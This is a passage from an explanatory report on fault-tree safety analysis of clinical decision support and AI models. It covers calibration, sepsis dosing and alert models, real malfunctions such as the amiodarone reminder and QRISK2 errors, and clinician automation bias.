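Operating and not operating have the same expected harm when p, the probability that the patient needs the operation, is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 per cent. Above that, operating has the lower expected harm. In general, the threshold is the harm of a needless intervention divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a needed one.

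The formula is only as reliable as its estimates, and doctors disagree about them. When Van Calster and colleagues consulted clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5 to 40 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent means accepting up to 19 needless operations for each needed one, while a threshold of 40 per cent means accepting at most 3 for every 2 needed ones. The 19-to-1 ratio is the same as in the invented example, where the lower threshold avoids 5 omissions but adds 95 false recommendations. A woman with a risk of 12 per cent could therefore get a recommendation for extensive surgery in one hospital and not in another, without either hospital making a mistake.

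Developers sometimes avoid arguing over the threshold by choosing the one that gives the fewest errors in their data. For ADNEX that would be 31 per cent. But this assumes that a missed cancer is no worse than a needless operation, which hardly any doctor or patient believes.

### When a patient with a low estimate turns out to be ill

Suppose that the threshold is 20 per cent and the model estimates a patient's risk at 10 per cent. The hospital sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to be ill. By the definition above, this is an error of omission, but the model may have worked perfectly. If it is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with that estimate will be ill. A hospital that treats none of the 100 will make about 10 omissions. If it lowers the threshold and treats them all, it will make about 90 false recommendations instead. The fault tree still has to count these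 errors, because the top event has occurred, even though no part of the system is broken.

Miscalibration, on the other hand, is a fault, and it shows only in groups of patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last:

- Mean: the average estimate matches the overall rate of illness.
- Weak: in addition, the estimates are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate.
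- Moderate: among patients with an estimate of 10 per cent, 10 in 100 are ill, and the same holds for every other estimate.
- Strong: the estimates are right for every combination of patient characteristics.

They regard the strong level as utopian. At the moderate level, "10 per cent" means what a doctor would take it to mean, but a model can reach this level and still overestimate the risk for one kind of patient while underestimating it for another. Checking for the moderate level takes a lot of data, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the illness and 200 without.

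The usual measure of a model's quality does not reveal miscalibration, because it depends only on whether the model ranks ill patients above well ones. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a heart attack model whose estimates are all 20 times too low. The ranking is unaffected, but a patient with a real risk of 40 per cent would hear that it was 2 per cent and go without preventive treatment. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two heart disease models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but at the same 20 per cent threshold, the well-calibrated one selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

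In effect, the second model was running at a lower threshold than anyone had chosen. Overestimation adds to the commission tree and underestimation adds to the omission tree. Either can affect a whole hospital's patients from the day the model goes live.

Researchers disagree about what to do when a model is badly calibrated in a new setting. The 2019 paper advises developers to consider updating it, but Swaminathan and colleagues object to doing so before anyone knows the cause. In their example, a hospital finds that another hospital's model for cancer recurrence is miscalibrated because the two grade tumours differently. If the hospital is about to adopt the other's grading method, the original model will soon be accurate there, and updating it would introduce an error. They also cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk, possibly because the study behind it recorded every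 family history of cancer, while ordinary medical records tend to mention only the alarming ones.

An analyst can treat miscalibration as an event in the fault tree and continue the tree down to its causes. Finding those causes takes expertise and data that a hospital may not have.

### How a model can be wrong when nothing has broken

A model can give a wrong answer even when every part of it works as designed, unlike a pump, which fails because something in it breaks. Burton (2022) explains how in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, using automated driving as his example. Limits in the training data or the design leave the model with an insufficiency, a kind of case that it handles badly. The insufficiency has no effect until the model receives an input of that kind, which he calls a triggering condition. The output is then wrong, and the system fails if later checks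 do not compensate for the error.

An analyst can write this with AND gates. A wrong output requires both the insufficiency and a triggering input, and harm also requires the checks to fail. The first gate offers less protection than it seems to, because the insufficiency is always present once training ends. Its probability is therefore 1, and errors occur as often as triggering inputs do. In the potassium example, the invented M of 0.02 might mean that the model always gets the dose wrong for dialysis patients and that 1 recommendation in 50 is for such a patient. M would then be higher on a kidney ward, even with the same model.

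This also changes which remedies work. Two pumps of the same make usually wear out at different times, so the second is a useful backup, but a second copy of a model has the same insufficiency as the first and will be wrong about the same patients. The lack of robustness in the Bern imaging example was an insufficiency of this kind. Burton treats breakdowns of the hardware and software that run the model as a separate problem, for which engineers have older standards. An analyst should give these breakdowns their own basic events, because they have different causes and need different data.

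### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes a reference standard, but some treatments have none. Sepsis, for example, is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that some decisions about sepsis are better than others, but a doctor cannot always know which at the time.

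The AI Clinician, published in 2018, recommends doses of both treatments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. The reward here is mainly for the patient surviving 90 days. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers trained the program on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, divided into four-hour blocks. In each block, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose for that state.

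Since they could not say which doses were right, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked experts which were clearly wrong. They settled on four unsafe decisions and counted how often the clinicians in the records had made them:

| Unsafe decision | Data points with a patient at risk | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|
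| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Over all 984,269 data points, they report 21,489 unsafe decisions by clinicians and 20,079 by the AI Clinician. (The four rows add up to 1,000 more than the clinicians' total, perhaps because some decisions meet two definitions.) They then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty, found by trial and error, for every unsafe decision. The new version made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians.

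These figures are weak evidence that the model is safer than a doctor. They come from the data used to train it, no patient received the doses it recommended, and the study did not check whether the unsafe decisions led to worse outcomes. Some of the clinicians' decisions were probably justified. For example, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and the records probably included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. Such cases raise the clinicians' count of unsafe decisions and make the model look safer by comparison. It would also be odd for specialists to make an obvious error more than half the time. They left low blood pressure untreated mainly in patients who were otherwise less ill, which may have been sensible.

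For a fault tree, the method is more useful than the result because it provides top events that can be checked. Anyone with the record can check whether "the patient receives the maximum dose of vasopressor despite high blood pressure" happened, but "the patient receives the wrong dose" cannot serve as a top event if nobody can recognise a wrong dose. However, the tree covers only the dangers on the experts' list, so it will never include a dose that is merely worse than another.

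The retrained model still made 18,929 unsafe recommendations because a penalty only discourages them. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be enforced only through large penalties, since the program can trade a penalty against a reward elsewhere. Other sepsis models have stricter limits. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) explicitly constrains vital signs to safe ranges, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey, reports a policy whose limits on vasopressors cut unsafe dose changes by 77.7 per cent. An absolute ban would remove every decision on the list, but it would also deny the patient with a brain haemorrhage the exception they need.

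A dose that is correct under one goal can be an error under another, so the analyst has to choose the goal before drawing the fault tree. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained one dosing policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths. Both policies were associated with less pain, but patients were slightly more likely to die when clinicians' doses agreed more closely with the first policy, and less likely to die when they agreed more closely with the second. These are correlations in old records and may reflect how ill the patients were.

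The 2022 study was followed by a test with doctors, but not yet with patients. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed invented recommendations to 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, in line with the earlier definitions. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of these, but also 29 per cent of the recommendations that the researchers considered safe. Their own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. In a pilot, doctors had agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels, according to the companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. This suggests that specialists can agree on which doses are dangerous even when they would prescribe different ones.

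Moving the AI Clinician to another department looks difficult. One study in *Beyond Prediction* examined whether it could work in emergency departments and found that fewer than 1 per cent of patients had complete data by the sixth hour. In September 2026, Zhao found that most research on reinforcement learning in healthcare still develops policies from old records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) also labels models for sepsis, ventilation and chemotherapy "Retrospective evaluation only".

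### Alternatives to yes-or-no events

**Abstention.** A model can have a third output, in which it makes no recommendation and passes the case to a clinician. The simplest way to arrange this is to use two thresholds. Suppose the invented hospital uses both of its thresholds at once, so that the model recommends treatment above the higher one, advises against it below the lower one, and abstains in between:

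| Model's output | Ill patients | Well patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends treatment | 40 | 95 |
| Abstains | 5 | 95 |
| Advises against treatment | 5 | 760 |

The model now makes only 5 omissions and 95 false recommendations, the better figure from each threshold, but clinicians have to decide about 100 patients by themselves. Five of these patients are ill, the same proportion as in the whole group, so the model has provided no information about these 100. Their risk has moved to a new branch of the tree, where the model abstains and the clinician decides wrongly or too late.

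Zhao argues that a policy that abstains appropriately can be worth more than one that always acts, even though it covers fewer patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists abstention among the remedies for poor calibration. But a model with an insufficiency may be confidently wrong, in which case its score will fall outside the middle band. The system needs another test to catch such cases, such as checking whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

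The analyst can define several top events by severity, such as a dose that requires extra monitoring and a dose that could kill, instead of the single event "a harmful dose". Festor and colleagues based their 2022 approach on a similar scheme of safe, warning and catastrophic states. Separate classes keep a few deadly errors from being overlooked among many trivial ones, and they let the hospital set a stricter limit for the worst class.

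But each class needs its own tree and its own data. If the invented M of 0.02 consisted of 0.019 minor errors and 0.001 potentially fatal ones, a hospital would see ten errors of any kind in about 500 recommendations but would need about 10,000 to see ten potentially fatal ones. The boundaries between classes can also be disputed. There is no agreed cut-off for low blood pressure, for example, so the 2022 study repeated its comparison over a range of values.

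A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each event can have several states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the events that influence it. An analyst can convert any fault tree into such a network by turning each gate into a table of zeros and ones, and can then replace those entries with values in between.

The potassium example already uses one such value for the chance that a wrong record gets past both checks together. A network can include a separate value for each check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clinician confirms 70 per cent of the harmful doses that come from wrong records, and that the rule-based program independently lets through 90 per cent of them. Then 63 per cent of such doses reach the patient, and the total risk is about 0.000365. Investigators can also use the network to work backwards from a harmful dose.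 With these figures, the chance that the record was wrong is 86 per cent, and they can revise it as they learn more.

Intensive care researchers have used Bayesian networks, but for prediction. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes one that forecast patients' need for fluid with an accuracy of 77.8 per cent. Replacing a fault tree's gates with a Bayesian network requires many more numbers. An event with three yes-or-no influences needs a table with 8 rows, and an event with five influences that each have three levels needs 243. Somebody has to measure or guess every row. The analyst also loses the short list of minimal cut sets. A wrong record that causes harm only 63 per cent of the time is not sufficient by itself, so an analyst looking for single points of failure has to decide how likely a cause must be to produce harm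 before it counts as one.

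## Which single failures have disabled real systems?

The potassium tree is an invented example in which one wrong record is enough to harm a patient. Hospitals have documented real cases in which one small change disabled a decision support system, sometimes for years. The best-documented cases involve rule-based reminders, which have no learned component, but they are also relevant to learned models, which depend on the same drug codes, data feeds and software updates.

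### Four malfunctions at one hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to their causes. One involved amiodarone, a drug that treats irregular heart rhythms but often makes the thyroid underactive. The hospital's software reminded clinicians to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule behind the reminder.

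The failure was hard to notice. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so no reminders were missing during the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the investigators happened to use this reminder in a demonstration, and it did not appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, 39 months after the code had changed.

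As a fault tree, with two other causes from the same hospital added, the case looks like this:

- A patient on amiodarone goes without a thyroid test (AND gate)
  - No reminder appears (OR gate)
    - The rule contains an outdated drug code
    - Someone has edited the rule by mistake
    - A service that the rule depends on has failed
  - The clinician does not think of the test unprompted

The outdated code is a single point of failure if the top event is a missing reminder, because it can stop the reminder by itself. If the top event is an untested patient, the clinician also has to forget the test, but a reminder is only worth having if clinicians forget fairly often.

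The mistaken edit affected a different reminder, for lead tests in two-year-olds. After the amiodarone case, Wright and colleagues plotted the daily number of alerts from all 201 active rules and saw that this reminder had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The hospital's change log listed no edits since 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic audit log unusable, so they restored old backup tapes. There they found that someone had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, but had entered no values that would satisfy them, so the reminder never appeared for any child. Whoever added them may have meant to edit another rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording it, and the reminder was working again long before anyone investigated.

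| Malfunction | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test reminder | Drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | 39 months | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test reminder | Mistaken edit | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Graphs of past alerts |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users complained at once |
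| Reminder to prescribe antiplatelet drugs | Drug classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

The same patient can trigger an alert many times, so the number of patients is much smaller than the number of alerts.

The two malfunctions that produced extra alerts ended within weeks, while the two that suppressed alerts lasted more than two years. Clinicians could see that the extra alerts were wrong and had reason to complain. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. The antiplatelet reminder recommended drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who were already taking one.

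In the antiplatelet case, the classification service had started to report that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class. This triggered a rule that checks for patients not taking such a drug. The same error would have disabled any rule that checks for patients taking one, such as a warning about bleeding, and probably nobody would have complained.

Because Brigham and Women's is only one hospital and had written its own software, Wright and colleagues also surveyed doctors in charge of information systems at other US hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Eighteen reported malfunctions caused by upgrades of their record software, and 18 reported malfunctions caused by changes to codes or data fields. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of them, while only 9 had found any through ongoing testing. The sample is small and not representative, and the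 survey probably undercounts missing alerts because most respondents relied on users to notice problems.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar causes of malfunction across organisations and record systems, including trouble with code updates, upgrades and moving rules from one computing environment to another. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, all involving the coding of how a patient takes a drug, for example by mouth or as a cream. Some of these errors produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

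### A risk score that misread the record

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. GPs in England have used it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. SystmOne, a record system made by TPP, had a built-in QRISK2 calculator that could take its inputs from the patient's record. In April 2016 TPP discovered that the calculator mistranslated some of the record's codes. Scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate, according to a letter from NHS England reproduced in Pulse's *In full*.

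The formula and the patient records were correct, but the step that filled in the calculator from the records was faulty. This failure resembles the wrong record in the potassium tree, except that a GP who opened the record would have seen the right data. That would have been little help, because nobody can work out a ten-year risk in their head. The online version of QRISK2 gave correct scores, and so did the built-in calculator if the GP cleared it and typed the data in. Comparing a few of these scores with the automatic ones could have exposed the error at any time in those seven years, but the calculator was filled in automatically so that doctors would not have to type in the data.

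The error was also a common cause of failure, because a patient who asked for a second opinion at another practice that used SystmOne could have received the same wrong score.

Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the scale of the error in its title. MHRA (2016), the UK agency for medicines and medical devices, stated that scores had been too high for some patients and too low for others, but that the overall risk was low. The overall risk can be low even when many scores are wrong, because an error changes treatment only if it moves the patient across the treatment threshold, which was a ten-year risk of 20 per cent until 2014 and 10 per cent afterwards. NHS England therefore asked GPs to begin with the likely errors of omission: patients who were not on statins and whose score had risen from below 20 per cent to above it.

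The harm was hard to measure even afterwards. The corrected scores used current data, so part of any increase could be due to the patient having aged. For patients already on statins, the drug had lowered the cholesterol level used in the formula, so nobody could tell what their score would have been without statins. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the MHRA had ordered the tool switched off and was investigating whether other tools in SystmOne had the same problem.

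### When there is no recommendation to review

When the system fails to recommend potassium for a patient who needs it, neither the clinician nor the dose check has anything to review. The tree for this top event is therefore short:

- A patient who needs potassium gets none (AND gate)
  - The system recommends nothing
  - No clinician notices the need unprompted

With the invented numbers used so far, 1 in 400 harmful recommendations gets past both the clinician and the dose check. If clinicians who receive no prompt overlook 1 in 5 of the patients who need potassium (also an invented number), then 80 of every 400 omissions reach the patient. At the same error rate, the model's errors would therefore reach patients 80 times as often if they were omissions rather than harmful recommendations.

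The 1 in 5 figure could also get worse after the system is introduced if clinicians take the absence of a recommendation as a sign that all is well, which is a form of automation bias. If a hospital calls its system safe because a clinician reviews every recommendation, that claim covers only the commission tree.

### Sepsis alerts

Models that warn of sepsis show how common omissions can be. Epic Systems, a US maker of health record software, released one in 2018 that scores each patient every 15 minutes and gives an alert when the score reaches a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67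 per cent. It gave an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 12 per cent involved sepsis.

The model was less useful than the 843 cases it caught suggest, because in most of them clinicians gave antibiotics in time anyway. It identified only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, 7 per cent of all those with sepsis.

Epic's sepsis model had an AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, of 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Developers who define cases this way cannot find out whether their model recognises the patients whom clinicians miss.

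University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The researchers suspected that the model was partly detecting clinicians' own suspicions, since doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and treatments that then appear in the record. If so, the two events in the omission tree are not independent. A clinician who does not suspect sepsis orders no tests, and without those tests the model may give no alert. The model is then least likely to flag the patients who most need an alert, those whose sepsis the clinician has missed.

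Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It performed better than the original, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Its performance fell only slightly when they excluded predictions made after clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

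To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The 40 per cent it missed therefore resulted from their choice of threshold. A hospital could choose a lower threshold to catch more cases, but this would cause more false alarms. Even at the 60 per cent setting, only 13 to 26 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis.

The new version also has a single point of failure, the complete blood count, which is a routine laboratory test. Without one, a patient's scores are unreliable in the first hour of care, and Epic advises researchers to disregard those scores. A late test therefore disables the model for that patient during that hour, whatever the alert threshold. Between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, so the 2026 study excluded them. Counting them as omissions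 raises the share of cases without a usable alert from 40 to 58 per cent at Michigan, where the problem was worst. The loss may be small, since an alert could have given clinicians less than an hour's notice in these cases.

The number of omissions a model makes also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system. One common definition gave 5,832 cases of sepsis, and another gave 2,366. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across definitions. The evidence is mixed on whether this version depends on clinicians' suspicions. Under the definition used to train it, the AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures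 or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

Muting repeated alerts is meant to help clinicians, but it can also cause omissions. Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it appears, to spare staff repeated false alarms, and the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues recommends this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUC was 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately, but 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when alerts were muted for eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms were suppressing the later alerts that mattered. The study is a preprint, and it tested the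 model without adapting it to local data. The other two studies found much higher AUCs for single predictions, at least 0.75 at horizons of 12 hours or less, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures. A hospital that mutes alerts should check how many true ones it loses.

According to Wong and colleagues, the sepsis models COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch generally have better published results than Epic's second version. These comparisons are rough unless someone runs the models on the same patients, since the choice of definition alone can change the AUC by 0.09. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, warns that models with impressive results in research can perform inconsistently in practice.

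### How long a failure stays hidden

The harm from a missing alert depends on how often the alert fails and on how long it takes someone to notice. The share of time for which it does not work is:

time broken / (time working before it breaks + time broken)

Suppose a reminder works for five years on average before it breaks, then stays broken for a year. It is out of action for 1 / (5 + 1) of the time, or about 17 per cent. Now suppose somebody tests it every month on a dummy patient, an invented record that should trigger the reminder. A failure can occur at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half a month before the next test exposes it. Half a month is 0.042 years, so the reminder is out of action for 0.042 / 5.042 of the time, or about 0.8 per cent.

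| How the hospital finds the failure | Average time broken | Share of time out of action |
|---|---|---|
| By luck, as late as in the lead test case | 850 days | 32% |
| By luck, after a year | 1 year | 17% |
| Monthly test | half a month | 0.8% |
| Weekly test | half a week | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the hospital repairs the reminder as soon as it learns of the failure. An extra day for repairs adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

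In the omission tree, this share is the probability of the event "no reminder appears". If clinicians forget 1 test in 5 without a reminder (again an invented figure), testing the reminder monthly cuts the chance that a patient misses the test from about 3.3 per cent to 0.17 per cent, even though the reminder breaks as often as before. If failures still lasted a year, the hospital would need a reminder that broke only once in 120 years to get the same improvement.

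The average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A reminder that is out of action 17 per cent of the time works for everyone for five years and then for no one for a year, rather than failing for every sixth patient throughout. Any failure that affects a whole system is concentrated in time like this, so a hospital can have an excellent record until the day something breaks.

A test patient also has to resemble the real patients. If the Boston hospital had created a dummy patient on amiodarone in 2008 and checked every month that the reminder appeared, the dummy would have kept the old code, 40, like the real patients from that time. The test would have kept passing while the reminder failed for every new patient. To catch the failure, the hospital would have needed to prescribe the drug to a new dummy patient for each test, with a start date more than a year in the past.

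Counting alerts is a useful second method. The lead test reminder went from a steady number of alerts each day to none, which a simple program could have noticed within days. Alerts from the amiodarone reminder declined so gradually that counting them would have taken far longer to reveal the failure, whereas a well-designed dummy patient would have revealed it within a month.

Testing a learned model with a dummy patient shows only that the software runs and gives a typical case a sensible score. To check that the model is still accurate, the hospital needs real patients with known outcomes, and collecting those cases takes longer. Michigan's part of the 2026 sepsis study included 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. At that rate, a hospital would need about 18 days to collect the 200 cases suggested for checking calibration. For a rarer illness or a smaller hospital, a loss of accuracy could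 go undetected for months.

### Failures that recur, and their remedies

Five kinds of event keep turning up as minimal cut sets with one member, at least for top events such as "no alert appears" or "the score is wrong":

| Event | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | Another patient's blood result in the record (the invented potassium case) | Compare with a source outside the record, such as a fresh sample |
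| Changed code or unit | Amiodarone, QRISK2 | List every rule and model that uses a code before changing it |
| Failed data feed | Drug classification service, missing blood count | Monitor the feed, and display "no score" when data are missing |
| Unsuitable threshold | A sepsis threshold copied from another hospital | Test the threshold on local patients |
| Unnoticed update or edit | Lead test reminder, software upgrade | Retest all rules after every change |

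Mistaken patient identity is the hardest of these failures to detect by testing, because it affects one patient at a time and the software keeps working normally. A changed unit is easier to detect. If a laboratory began to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value would become 88 times as large. A program that compares each day's average with the previous day's would detect this at once. Changed codes are harder to detect because codes have no meaningful average, which is why Wright and colleagues wanted software that shows which rules a change will affect.

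A failed feed is more dangerous if it leaves the screen looking normal. A clinician who sees "no score" knows that the model has not assessed the patient, but one who sees no alert cannot tell whether the patient is healthy or a blood count is missing. A complete outage is obvious, although it can disable the record, the model and the dose check together. *Electronic patient record systems risk from loss of functionality* announces that HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, has opened an inquiry into planned and unplanned losses of these systems, including partial loss of function and loss of access.

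Thresholds do not transfer well between hospitals. The second Epic model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases even with no fault in the software.

After an update, Wright and colleagues recommend that an analyst who did not make the change retest both the changed rule and the existing rules in the live system. Hospitals can automate much of this testing. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes a team that wrote automated tests for an alert, then monitored it in the live system for about 24 hours before making it visible to clinicians. No user reported a fault afterwards. This is good evidence that the alert did not appear where it shouldn't, but weak evidence that it appeared everywhere it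 should, because users rarely report a missing alert.

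## How much protection does the clinician's review give?

In the invented potassium example, C is the chance that the clinician misses an error in the recommended dose, and its value is 0.05. Under an AND gate, C has to be the chance that the clinician misses the error given that the model has made one. This can be much higher than the average rate at which a hospital's clinicians get doses wrong, so that rate would be the wrong value for C.

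Suppose a clinician confirms every recommendation without reading it. This clinician catches none of the model's errors, so the correct value of C is 1. Yet with the invented M of 0.02, the clinician's overall error rate is the same as the model's, 2 per cent, which is lower than the 5 per cent in the example.

Careful clinicians can also do worse than their average when the model is wrong. Some patients are hard for anyone to judge, so the cases the model gets wrong tend to be harder for the clinician too. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of doing one's own check, can also make clinicians give up a correct judgement they would have reached alone. A check is independent only if it is no more likely to miss an error when the model has failed than it is on average.

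Nuclear engineers faced this problem when they included human errors in their fault trees. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, imagine an operator who has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. One open valve would be enough, but an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other, so the second valve gives no protection against forgetting.

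### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann's method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. It has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, each with a formula for the chance that the later action fails if the earlier one has failed. An analyst can use the same formulas for a clinician who checks a model. N is the chance that the clinician would miss an error if the check were independent. The last two columns use the invented values N = 0.05 and M = 0.02, and assume that there is no other check:

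| Dependence | Chance of missing a model error | With N = 0.05 | Chance that an error passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.0975 | 0.002 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.186 | 0.0037 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.525 | 0.0105 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The same model and the same clinician can therefore let through 1 error in 1,000 recommendations or 1 in 50, depending on the row. Hiring better clinicians has a limited effect, because even a clinician with an N of zero misses half of the model's errors with high dependence and 1 in 7 with moderate dependence.

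Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

chance of a miss = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, with values of 0, 5, 14.3, 50 and 100 per cent for the five levels. For a clinician's review, a is the share of the model's errors that the clinician misses, out of those the clinician would have caught if the check were independent.

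The five values are expert judgements. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once there were data, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate such values from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of actions, a ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials in which both actions failed only once or twice, so the figures are very rough. The experiments also involved one person carrying out successive steps, rather than a person checking a machine.

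The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a method for assessing how the failure of one action changes the context of the next. This approach is also useful in a hospital, where a wrong recommendation changes the context of the review by giving the clinician a plausible dose to start from.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.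 About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Across all six cases, physicians with error-free advice gave the right diagnosis as their first choice 90.5 per cent of the time. Physicians whose advice contained errors in three of the cases did so 76.1 per cent of the time. The adjusted difference was 18 percentage points. If the three cases with errors account for the whole unadjusted difference, the second group was right in only about 62 per cent of them.

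The trial probably exaggerates the harm, because it compares bad advice with good advice. Some physicians who received bad advice may have failed because they lacked good advice, and would have failed without any AI too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least part of the effect is real harm.

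Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the effect more directly by having each physician answer every question twice. Their system, CORA, is a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their own answer. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes rather than planted errors.

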